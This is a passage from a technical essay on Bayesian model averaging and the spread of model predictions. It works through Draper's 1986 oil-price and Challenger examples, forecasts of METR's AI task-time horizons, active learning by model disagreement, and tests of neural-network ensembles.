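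The proof assumes that the posterior gathers around one best value. Two equally wrong models with different forecasts don't meet that condition, so the power still matters. With 520 heads, a power of 0.1 lowers the weight of the 0.6 model to 0.84 and the averaged chance of heads to 0.57. Tempering can therefore help with near ties and small samples, but it won't correct an error that all the candidate models share.

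*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* notes that raising the likelihood to a single power can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once. It also describes a justification for such posteriors that doesn't require a true model: the posterior is the distribution that best balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior, and the power sets how much each counts. Model weights computed this way are defensible as a compromise, but like bagged weights, they are not probabilities that a model is true.

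### One larger model

The last remedy replaces the separate models with one continuous model. If the coin's chance of heads can take any value, 520 heads in 1,000 tosses give an estimate of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.016. Weight can no longer jump from one model to another, and the true value of 0.5 is well within the plausible range. Oelrich and colleagues use their theorem to explain that this helps because every version of a continuous model has close neighbours, so the result never depends on a choice between a few distant options.

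Among the nine economic models, the base model estimates the parameters that the variants fix, so each variant is a special case of it. An analyst who uses only the base model doesn't need the weights. If the data don't determine a parameter precisely, the base model's forecasts include that uncertainty, and the disagreement between variants becomes part of the parameter variance. The uranium models C5 and C6 share three reactions and differ in a fourth, so one model with both versions of the fourth reaction would contain them both, though the 120 measurements might not be enough to estimate it well.

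In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman recommends fitting the larger model even when the candidate models seem incompatible, though he admits that he doesn't usually follow this advice himself. The larger model needs informative priors to pull poorly supported coefficients towards zero, which BMA does by giving some weight to models that omit those coefficients. If an analyst has to use vague priors, he says, averaging or selecting among small models can work better than fitting the large one. The larger model can also be wrong.

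### What to report when one model has the weight

When the effective number of models is near one, an analyst should report more than the weights. In the example of A, B and C with ten times the data, the spread is 0.7. If resampling gives A's 5-unit lead over B a standard deviation of 4, A beats B in 89% of resamples, and bagging gives A a weight of about 0.87 and raises the spread to about 11. The analyst should publish the lead with its standard deviation and the share of resamples each model wins, along with the weights. Weights under a second plausible prior or error structure would also help, since one assumption about errors can change the results a lot, as in the uranium example.

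The report should include the three models' unweighted forecasts of 100, 110 and 130. This takes no extra work, and it lets readers who know that B and C are still plausible on other grounds take those forecasts into account. The report should also state that the spread of 0.7 assumes one of the three models is true.

Simulation can also show how well the data can distinguish between models. *Numerical Investigation of Preferential Flow Paths in Enzymatically Induced Calcite Precipitation* (2025), a study of minerals that form underground, generates artificial data from each model and computes the weights of all the models on them. If data simulated from model B often give model A most of the weight, a high weight for A on the real data is weak evidence for A. The same calculation can treat the real data as if they came from another model, to show which of the models they resemble.

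None of these checks measures how well the leading model matches reality, so the report also needs a direct test of fit. For the waste repository, the typical error was 7.6 times the assumed noise, so a reader could have seen that the fit was poor whatever the weights were. Where past forecasts exist, the size of their errors is a better basis for the published interval than a near-zero spread of predictions.

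## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Old forecasts are a harsher check than resampling and held-out tests, which stay close to the data an analyst already has. Conditions have had time to change since the forecasts were made, and the outcomes are now known. Draper based much of his 1995 case for averaging on two such forecasts, the price of oil in 1986 and the risk to the space shuttle Challenger. His tables are detailed enough to show where the extra uncertainty came from.

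### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about supply, demand and growth. One of these, the reference scenario, represented the general trends they thought plausible. In their summary, they warned readers not to treat its prices as a forecast, but they also concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would.

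Under the reference scenario, the ten models' forecasts of the 1986 oil price had an equally weighted average of about $39 a barrel, and the spread of their forecasts implied 90% limits of $27 and $51. Governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion worldwide in the early 1980s based on forecasts like this. The actual 1986 price was about $13, more than three standard deviations below the average.

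Those limits covered only the disagreement between models within one scenario. Draper added uncertainty about which scenario would occur and about each model's own error. He gave each scenario a probability, from 0.32 for the reference scenario down to 0.04, based on how many unusual conditions had to hold at once. He assumed that each model's error had a standard deviation of a quarter of its forecast. The combined forecast for 1986 has a mean of $46 and a standard deviation of about $30. Its variance of 895 splits into 354 between scenarios, 363 between models within a scenario, and 178 for the models' own errors.

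Draper argues that decision makers who had seen this forecast would have hedged much more, and that it could have been made in 1980. The actual price of $13 is only 1.1 standard deviations below the new mean, but the distribution is lopsided. Its 1% point is $14, its 5% point is $20, and its 95% point is $92, so the forecast still gave a price of $13 or lower a chance of less than 1%.

| Scenario | Weight | Mean of the ten models | Standard deviation across models | Share of variance between scenarios |
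|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.32 | $39 | $8 | 5% |
| Sudden drop in production by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | 0.04 | $82 | $44 | 15% |
| The same drop, with demand that responds little to price | 0.04 | $121 | $67 | 63% |
| Optimistic | 0.04 | $29 | $5 | 3% |
| The other eight together | 0.56 | $33 to $59 | $7 to $22 | 15% |

The two OPEC scenarios hold 8% of the weight but supply more than three-quarters of the variance between scenarios and 71% of the variance between models. Without them, the standard deviation would be about $17 instead of $30, and the actual price of $13 would lie 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. Including these two scenarios of extremely expensive oil therefore made the collapse in price look less surprising, even though it raised the average forecast from $41 to $46, further from the actual price.

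The low end of the forecast depends mostly on the error that Draper assumed for each model. For a model that predicts $39, a price of $13 is 2.7 standard deviations away if the standard deviation is a quarter of the forecast. If it is a twentieth, the bottom of the range he considered, the price is 13 standard deviations away. He chose both the error and the scenario weights knowing the 1986 price, and he did not update the weights with data. He reached similar conclusions with other sets of weights, but the two sets he lists that differ most from his own give only 10% and 3% to the optimistic scenario, which came closest to the actual price.

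In his reply to the paper's discussants, Draper suggested that updating the weights each year with actual prices would have shifted weight towards the optimistic scenario, narrowed the forecast, and put $13 fewer standard deviations from its centre. The 1980 figures don't support the last claim. With all the weight on the optimistic scenario, the mean is $29 and the standard deviation about $9, so $13 is 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. A method that also revised each model's forecast every year could do better. Aart de Vos, one of the discussants, recommended time-series models of that kind, whose intervals widen as they forecast further ahead.

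Another discussant, A. S. C. Ehrenberg, asked why the paper covered only catastrophes and none of the thousands of successes. A wider interval nearly always looks better on a forecast picked because it failed. Testing whether averaging gives intervals of the right width requires cases chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, Challenger exploded shortly after take-off. Investigators traced the explosion to a joint in one of its two booster rockets that rubber O-rings had failed to seal. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would make the O-rings fail. The predicted temperature at launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F.

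Each flight had six such joints, so there were 138 records of whether the first of a joint's two O-rings had eroded. In 1989 S. R. Dalal and two co-authors fitted a logistic regression, in which the probability of erosion follows an S-shaped curve in temperature. At 31°F the model gave a mean probability of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1, which is about as much information as observing three joints at that temperature would provide. Draper thought this was too much for a prediction 22 degrees below the range of the data.

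Draper gave equal prior probability to six regressions and computed their weights with an approximation close to BIC. The first three in the table differ only in the exact shape of the S-curve.

| Regression | Weight | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 0.282 | 0.97 | 18% |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 0.286 | 0.90 | 1% |
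| Temperature, probit curve | 0.300 | 0.85 | 1% |
| Logistic, with the pressure used in leak tests | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Logistic, with temperature squared | 0.063 | 0.54 | 54% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.005 | 0.05 | 25% |

All the regressions except the last give almost identical curves over the temperatures of the earlier flights and separate only below 53°F. The averaged mean is still 0.88. The variance is 0.0338 within models and 0.0135 between them, for a total of 0.0473, more than twice the variance from the logistic regression alone. The 90% interval widens from (0.5, 1) to (0.33, 1).

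Nearly all of this widening comes from the last two regressions, which together have less than 7% of the weight. Without them the total variance would be about 0.024, hardly more than the logistic regression's 0.023. The data count most strongly against one of the two. The other can imply that the risk falls again as the temperature drops, which contradicts what engineers know about rubber. Murray Aitkin excluded squared temperature from his analysis for that reason. He kept only the three S-curves, used a different calculation, and still found much more uncertainty than with one logistic curve, so the amount of widening also depends on the approximations.

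The explosion can't show which interval was better, because one flight is very weak evidence about whether a probability was 0.6 or 0.9. Dalal and colleagues had already concluded that the risk of launching at 31°F was unacceptable, and averaging only strengthened that conclusion by widening the distribution. The weights were more useful, because some of those involved in the launch decision had favoured the view that temperature made no difference, and the 138 records reduced the probability of that view from one in six to one in 200.

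Michael Lavine, who had analysed the same data in 1991, considered what would happen with more flights in the same temperature range. If there had been 2,300 flights instead of 23, with the same pattern, the ratios between the weights of the three S-curves would be raised to the hundredth power, because the curves have the same number of parameters. The probit curve would then have about 120 times the weight of the logistic one. The spread at 31°F would almost disappear, and so would the uncertainty about the curve's parameters, even though the shuttle would still never have flown below 53°F.

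### Models that fit alike and predict differently

Draper recommends adding a model to the set if it has a substantial posterior weight and its predictions differ substantially from those of the models already there. He calls this "staking out the corners in model space" and credits the idea to *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987). The Challenger regression with leak-test pressure has about the same weight as the one with squared temperature, but it adds nothing to the spread because its predictions match the average prediction.

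David Spiegelhalter, who opened the discussion of Draper's paper, measured the second condition by how much expected log score a forecaster loses by using one model instead of the average of all of them. He applied this measure to Darwin's plant heights, using six error distributions that ranged from very heavy-tailed to normal. Using the distribution with the largest weight, 0.29, lost three times as much as using a neighbouring one with a weight of 0.18. He advised worrying less about the models' probabilities and more about their consequences.

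Oelrich and colleagues found that the weights are most likely to depend on luck with this kind of set, a few models at the corners. The problem did not arise with the Challenger data because they were scarce, and the effective number of models was 3.9. Spiegelhalter proposed, and Draper agreed, that the set should change with the sample, from a few distinct models when data are scarce to finer gradations as data accumulate.

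Finer gradations help within the range of the data, but they don't solve Lavine's problem. The spread at 31°F persists however many warm flights are added only if the set contains models that data from those flights can't distinguish. One example is a regression that follows the logistic curve exactly down to 53°F and then levels off. It would always fit the warm flights as well as the logistic regression does, so the ratio of their weights would stay at whatever the analyst chose at the start. The spread would then reflect the analyst's judgment about cold rubber, which is reasonable to report if readers know that it didn't come from the data.

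Several discussants disliked putting numbers on such judgments. David Cox had chaired the group that wrote a 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales, which showed forecasts from 11 models and discussed their merits in two pages of prose. He thought that giving the models probabilities might have lent the report "an air of bogus quantification". John Tukey preferred to discard the models that the data made unreasonable and then use the most cautious of the rest. Draper replied that a government with a fixed budget can't plan for the worst case of every problem at once, so it has to weigh the possibilities. He is right about the budget, but the oil forecast shows how much the result then depends on weights that nobody can check.

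### Probability for a model nobody listed

After what happened in 1986, forecasters may want to reserve some probability for possibilities outside the set they considered. Draper calls this category "other" and concludes that the problem has no solution, because nobody knows how much probability to reserve or where to put it. He asks how much probability a forecaster should have given to something like the 1973 oil embargo several years before it happened.

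Where a forecaster places the probability reserved for "other" can matter more than how much is reserved. Draper's combined forecast gave just under a 1% chance of a price of $13 or less. If he had reserved 5% for "other" and spread it evenly between $0 and $200, that chance would have risen only to about 1.2%. Spreading the same 5% evenly between $0 and $20 would have raised it to about 4%. But a forecaster who puts the 5% there has already thought of a collapse in the price, and could add it as a thirteenth scenario.

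In very small problems, an analyst can write "other" out in full. For example, two models of a fair coin might put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.95, while a third allows any chance of heads and has a prior probability of only 0.1%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the third model holds practically all the weight. It can gain weight because it assigns a probability to every sequence of tosses and so has a marginal likelihood. Nobody can write a model that covers everything in the oil market, so "other" has no marginal likelihood there and Bayes's theorem cannot update it. The forecaster has to raise its share by hand when the listed models start to fit badly.

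A record of past errors partly avoids the problem because it includes errors whose causes nobody listed. Draper describes a procedure he calls retrospective calibration. The analyst picks a series of past dates, forecasts what came next as if each date were the present, and adjusts the prior weights until the spread of the forecasts roughly matches the size of the errors. Benedikt Pötscher objected that this uses the data twice, once for the prior and once for the posterior, which is close to the fault that averaging was meant to correct. The procedure also needs a long history. A forecaster in 1980 could have calibrated on the price rises of the 1970s, but those would have given little idea of how fast the price could fall.

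### How long a task can AI finish?

A recent forecast has the same structure as the Challenger problem, with time in place of temperature. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an exponential trend in these horizons, and many people have extended it into the future.

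In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves for the growth of AI ability to METR's data up to the end of 2025. The four fit about equally well. The table gives the average dates when the horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ability, so an exponential horizon | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
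| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, also accelerating on these data | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating, with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss did not compute posterior weights, and used a 50–50 split between the two accelerating curves only as an example. With equal weights on the three curves that reach both thresholds, the standard deviation between their predicted dates is about 4 months for a one-month horizon and 13 months for a 125-year horizon. If the intervals are roughly bell-shaped, the variance between curves is slightly smaller than the variance within them at one month, and 1.6 times as large at 125 years. The saturating curve can't be included in this calculation because it predicts no date to average. A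 forecaster who gives it any weight would have to report probabilities instead. With equal weights on all four curves, for example, there is a nearly 25% chance that the horizon never reaches a month.

Weights based on fit could have hidden most of this disagreement. The fit scores (leave-one-out log scores) differ by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as no real difference, but pseudo-BMA would turn a 6-point gap into odds of 400 to one.

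The spread also leaves out uncertainty about an assumption all four curves share, that a task's average difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Moss also warns that the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the human time for 29% of the tasks is an expert's estimate, not a measurement.

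The spread also leaves out mistakes made in building a model. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's trend to predict when an AI system would match the best engineers of a leading AI company at any coding task. Critics found errors in the calculation. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing them and making other suggested improvements moved one author's median from August 2027 to November 2029. This 27-month shift is about twice the standard deviation between Moss's three curves at the farther threshold.

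Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, declined to fit a saturating curve, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and gives almost no information about the ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to 15 leading AI systems released up to November 2025. Its mean squared error on those systems was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised the error of the logarithm.

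The paper's S-curve reached its midpoint, half its ceiling, in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. In March 2026, a month after the paper appeared, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. The curve that fitted past data twelve times better was therefore wrong within about a month of publication. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher, describes software forecasts from January 14 that already looked much too conservative a month later.

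Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, so it can't be used to check that prediction. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements beyond that length unreliable.

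## Experiments that use the spread to choose data or flag doubtful predictions

The four curves that Moss fitted to METR's data give similar estimates for past AI systems but different ones for future systems, so measuring newer systems on longer tasks is most likely to distinguish between them. The spread of predictions can help choose useful measurements in other problems too. It can also flag doubtful predictions, which a forecaster can then withhold or pass to a person. Both uses can work even when the spread is a poor estimate of the size of the error, because they only require it to rank cases correctly by how doubtful they are.

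### Measuring where the models disagree

Machine-learning researchers have a name, query by committee, for choosing data by disagreement. The procedure runs in rounds:

1. The analyst fits every model in the set to the data collected so far.
2. For each measurement that could come next, the analyst computes how much the models' predictions differ.
3. The analyst makes the measurement with the largest disagreement, adds the result to the data, and starts again.

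*Activized Learning* (2011) describes a simple version for yes-or-no labels, in which the analyst asks for a label only if the remaining models disagree about it. Suppose each model predicts that a rubber joint will fail below a particular temperature, and the remaining models put that temperature anywhere from 40°F to 60°F. A test at 70°F would add no information, because they all predict that the joint will hold. A test at 50°F halves the range, and five tests, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it from 20 degrees to less than one.

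This saving depends on one of the rules in the set being right, because then any label they all give must also be right and the analyst can skip the test. But suppose joints also fail above 90°F, which none of the rules allows for. The rules then all predict that a joint holds at 95°F, so the procedure never tests one there, whereas random testing would eventually have found the problem.

Concentration of weight does less harm here than it does to an interval. With two models, the spread at an input $x$ is $w_1 w_2\,(\mu_1(x)-\mu_2(x))^2$. The factor $w_1 w_2$ is the same at every input, so the input with the largest spread is the same whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.999 and 0.001. With more models, the weights can change which input has the largest spread, and a model with little weight but extreme predictions can determine where many of the measurements are taken, much as model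 C supplied most of the spread in the price forecast.

*An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* uses the between-model variance to decide where to run a slow computer simulation next. The method combines an accurate simulator with a rough one that takes a seventh as much computation. A Gaussian process fitted to the rough runs gives a first estimate of the output, and another, fitted to the accurate runs, corrects it. The study does this under four assumptions about how smooth the output is and averages the four predictions with BMA. The next run is at the input where the four predictions differ most, using the simulator with the larger expected reduction in variance per unit of computation.

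The study tested the procedure on four standard functions with two to six inputs, starting from 30 different designs. The procedure began with five accurate runs per input and added as many as five more. The study then compared the procedure's typical error with that of a design that spread ten accurate runs per input evenly from the start.

| Test function | Inputs | Result of choosing runs by disagreement |
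|---|---|---|
| Currin | 2 | Beat the even design's error of 0.083 after about 14 accurate runs instead of 20 |
| Park 1 and Park 2 | 4 | Quickly approached the even design's error |
| Hartmann | 6 | Average error fell below the even design's 0.107 early, varied a lot between repetitions, and ended lower |

The gains don't show that between-model variance is the best criterion, because the error comparison includes no other adaptive rule. When the study used the total variance instead, many runs went to the edges of the input range, while the runs chosen by between-model variance went to places where the output bends sharply.

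The study's justification for its rule is also weak. The squared error of the models' average equals their average squared error minus the spread, and the study concludes from this identity that sampling where the spread is large will reduce the error. But the identity implies that, for a given average squared error of the models, their average is already more accurate where the spread is large. A better reason for the rule is that some of the models must be wrong where they disagree strongly, and a run there helps to show which.

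Analysts can also use disagreement among predictions to decide which part of a system needs more data. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, consider simulations assembled from fitted parts, such as a model of customer arrivals and a model of how a contact centre routes calls. They draw many plausible versions of each part, by refitting it to resampled data or sampling from its posterior, and run the simulation with different combinations. A tree-based method then scores how much each part contributes to the variation in the output, and the analyst collects data on the part with the highest score. The scores leave out bias, which Ghasemloo and colleagues propose to estimate separately when records from the real system exist.

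### Disagreement measured by entropy

When the outcome is a label rather than a number, the usual measure of disagreement is based on entropy. The entropy of a forecast that gives probability $p_c$ to outcome $c$ is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. It is zero when the forecast is certain, and for a yes-or-no question it peaks at 0.693 when the chance is 50%. The mutual-information criterion is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the models' predictions:

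$$I = H\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k\Big) - \sum_k w_k\, H(p_k) .$$

It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

In the recession example, models A, B and C give recession probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the averaged forecast is 36%. The averaged forecast has an entropy of 0.653. The models' own entropies are 0.500, 0.693 and 0.325, with a weighted average of 0.554. The criterion is the difference, 0.099.

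That number is also how much the analyst should expect to learn about which model is true. Before the outcome is known, the three weights have an entropy of 0.885. If the recession comes, Bayes's theorem changes them to 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, and their entropy rises to 1.035 because the leading model predicted poorly. If it doesn't come, they become 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to 0.647. The average of these two entropies, weighted by the 36% and 64% chances of the outcomes, is 0.786, which is 0.099 below the starting value.

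*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) traces the quantity to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the information in an experiment, and notes that a 1998 version of query by committee used the same term. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named it Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), as it is now known in machine learning. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) uses it to choose galaxy images for people to label.

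The criterion distinguishes between cases that have the same averaged forecast. In each row below, two equally weighted models have an average forecast of 50%.

| Chances given by the two models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 1% and 99% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

If both models predict 50%, the outcome gives no information about which is better, but if one predicts 1% and the other 99%, it gives strong evidence. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise distinguishes members that are all uncertain from members that make confident but conflicting predictions, and calibrates the two kinds of uncertainty separately. With more than two models, the criterion also depends on how the predictions are split. In an example from *Information Condensing Active Learning* (2020), ten equally likely models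 each predict one label with certainty. The criterion is 0.325 if nine predict the same label and one predicts another, and 0.940 if seven predict the same label and the other three predict three different labels.

Like the variance, this criterion shrinks when the weight is concentrated on one model. If model D joins the set with its weight of 0.988 and forecasts a 30% chance of recession, the criterion falls from 0.099 to about 0.001. An analyst who stops collecting data once the criterion is small would stop here, whether or not D is right.

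For choosing data, the criterion is the better measure because it leaves out noise, which more data can't remove. The entropy of the average is better for deciding whether to trust a single prediction, because noise can make a prediction wrong just as easily as an uncertain model can. Several of the experiments on neural networks have results consistent with this reasoning.

### Averaging over the parameters of one network

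A neural network is a flexible formula with thousands to billions of parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Bayesian model averaging for a network usually means averaging over settings of these parameters:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

Each setting $\theta$ acts as a model, weighted by the posterior distribution. Nobody can compute the integral over $\theta$ exactly for a modern network, so researchers approximate it.

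The most faithful approximation is long-run sampling. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and periodically records its position, which represents one setting of the model's parameters. In the long run, the recorded settings occur in proportion to their posterior probability. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran this method on 512 specialised chips for a 20-layer network that classifies small photographs. It took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data, and they present it as a way to study posteriors, not as a practical method.

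Variational methods need much less computation. They approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, usually an independent bell curve for each parameter. The result describes only one region of the posterior.

A deep ensemble is even simpler. The researcher trains the same network several times on the same data, each time with different random starting parameters and a different random order of examples, and weights the predictions equally. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that, in the 2017 study that introduced the method, five networks did much better than one and using more than ten added little.

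The law of total variance applies to continuous parameter settings as it does to a set of distinct models, with an integral in place of the sum. The spread equals the expected squared error if some parameter setting reproduces the true process and the posterior is correct.

But all the parameter settings share one architecture, one set of training data and one assumption about noise. In the three-part split of the variance, their disagreement belongs to the part due to parameters, and it can't reveal that a different kind of model would predict something else. One benefit of averaging over a single network's parameters is that the width of the prior matters less than it does for distinct models, whose weights it can decide. Izmailov and colleagues found that such averaging beat ordinary training at every prior width they tried.

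The analogy is looser for deep ensembles, whose weights are not posterior probabilities. In an ensemble of five networks, each has a weight of one fifth however well it fits, so the effective number of models is always five. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that the spread can still be narrow when the networks share an error.

An ensemble's spread can also depend on the scale of its random starting values, a training setting unrelated to the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for a linear model with more parameters than observations. Training changes only the combinations of parameters that the data constrain and leaves the rest at their starting values. At a new input $x$, the variance across the ensemble is then $\alpha^2 \lVert P x\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting values and $Px$ is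 the component of $x$ orthogonal to every training input. The exact posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert P x\rVert^2$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prior. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the ensemble's variance is a hundred times too small.

This is a serious objection to treating an ensemble's spread as an error estimate, but it matters less for choosing data. The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so in this example the ensemble and the exact posterior rank the inputs identically. Real networks are not linear, and researchers often stop training early, so the two rankings may differ in practice.

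### Long-run sampling and shifted inputs

Izmailov and colleagues used the long-run samples as a close approximation to the true posterior, and checked the methods that need less computation against them. They tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a second version of its test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. As a benchmark, they measured how well one run of the sampler agreed with the combined results of two others.

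| | Long-run sampling | Deep ensemble of 50 | Variational method | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 89.6% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 70.9% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Same label as the sampler, ordinary images | 94.0% | 91.5% | 88.8% | 85.5% |
| Same label as the sampler, corrupted images | 86.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.0% |

Deep ensembles come closer to the posterior than the variational method, although many people describe them as non-Bayesian. On ordinary images, averaging over the posterior gives the most accurate predictions. For some test images, the probability of the correct label swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 as the sampler moved from one network to another.

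On corrupted images, the long-run sampler, the most faithful version of BMA, does no better than a single network and worse than the approximations. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In its most striking case, heavy pixelation, averaging over the posterior classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for one conventionally trained network. On ordinary images, the averaged networks were more than five percentage points more accurate than the single network.

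The cause is easiest to see with handwritten digits. In the standard training images, the corner pixels are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A parameter that multiplies a corner pixel then has no effect on any training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior. The sampler therefore gives it a random value, while ordinary training, which penalises large parameters, pushes it to zero.

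Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel of a test image. Suppose also that 100 of the pixels were black in all the training images, and that the prior on their parameters has a standard deviation of 0.2. In each sampled network, these 100 pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2 to the input of every unit in the first layer, while in the conventionally trained network they add nothing.

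The same thing happens whenever the training inputs obey some fixed linear relation and the test inputs break it. Noise tends to break such relations, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them, which matches the pattern of failures. Deep ensembles largely avoid this problem because they average networks in which training has pushed the unused parameters towards zero. The posterior here stays too wide in directions that the data don't constrain, which is the reverse of the problem in Minka's three circles, where the weight concentrated on one classifier.

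The sampled networks' extra disagreement on a noisy image is in principle a valid warning, because the image is unlike their training data. But the random parameters that cause the disagreement also make the averaged prediction worse, and the prior determines the size of both effects.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that allows little variation along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, the averaged networks were competitive with deep ensembles, especially on noisy images and on images from a different source. They still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

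### Withholding doubtful predictions

To test whether disagreement identifies likely errors, a researcher sorts the test cases from most to least disagreement, withholds the top 10%, for example, and measures the error on the rest. If disagreement is a good signal, the remaining predictions are mostly correct. The important comparison is with a single network's own uncertainty, such as the probability it gives to its chosen label or the width of its interval, which requires no extra computation.

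Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that the diversity of an ensemble's members, however they measured it, contributed little to its uncertainty estimates on data unlike the training data. They also found that a single larger network could match the ensemble. On this account, ensembles work mainly because they predict better.

One remaining argument for ensembles is that averaging over several training runs should make a classifier's ranking of cases by confidence more stable. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) shows that retraining the same classifier can change this ranking substantially, especially among its most confident predictions.

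Tests published in 2026 mostly find disagreement alone to be a weak reason to withhold a prediction:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) | Ensembles classifying photographs in 100 classes | Confidence in the chosen label beat mutual information for withholding predictions |
| *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) | Random forest, boosted trees and logistic regression detecting faults in machine bearings | Disagreement was the worst of five scores |
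| *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) | Five networks, each predicting a number and an interval | Disagreement between the networks' predictions lost to interval width on 18 of 20 data sets |

The bearing study is the closest to BMA's usual setting because its three models are of different kinds. Its score is the error rate averaged over all possible shares of withheld cases, so lower is better. The entropy of the averaged prediction scored 0.392, plain confidence 0.405 and disagreement 0.445. The whole ensemble didn't clearly beat the best single model using its own confidence.

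The singular-value study explains the pattern. The networks may misclassify a familiar photograph because it is ambiguous or because they haven't learned enough. Confidence reflects both causes, while mutual information reflects only the second. Mutual information was the more useful score for spotting images from outside the training classes.

A method built to detect unfamiliar images can do much better than Bayesian model averaging. In the 2021 tests of long-run sampling, the sampled networks' confidence separated photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A deep ensemble scored 0.85 and a specialised detector scored 0.99.

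A score can also combine disagreement with confidence. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, start from a rule that looks only at the two most probable labels. If their averaged probabilities are $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and the standard deviations across the ensemble are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the classifier answers only when

$$\bar p_1 - k s_1 > \bar p_2 + k s_2 ,$$

where the user sets $k$ according to how much risk is acceptable. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 and standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.08, the rule answers at $k = 1$, since 0.50 exceeds 0.38. At $k = 2$ it abstains, since 0.40 is less than 0.46.

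Like all uses of disagreement, the rule misses doubt that the members share. If every member gives the top two labels 34% and 33%, the standard deviations are almost zero and the rule allows an answer, though the prediction is close to a guess. Gillis and colleagues instead use the score $1 - (1 - e^{-r})\,\bar p_1$, where $r = (\bar p_1 - \bar p_2)/(s_1 + s_2)$ and a higher score means more doubt. The score is 0.51 in the first case and about 0.66 in this one.

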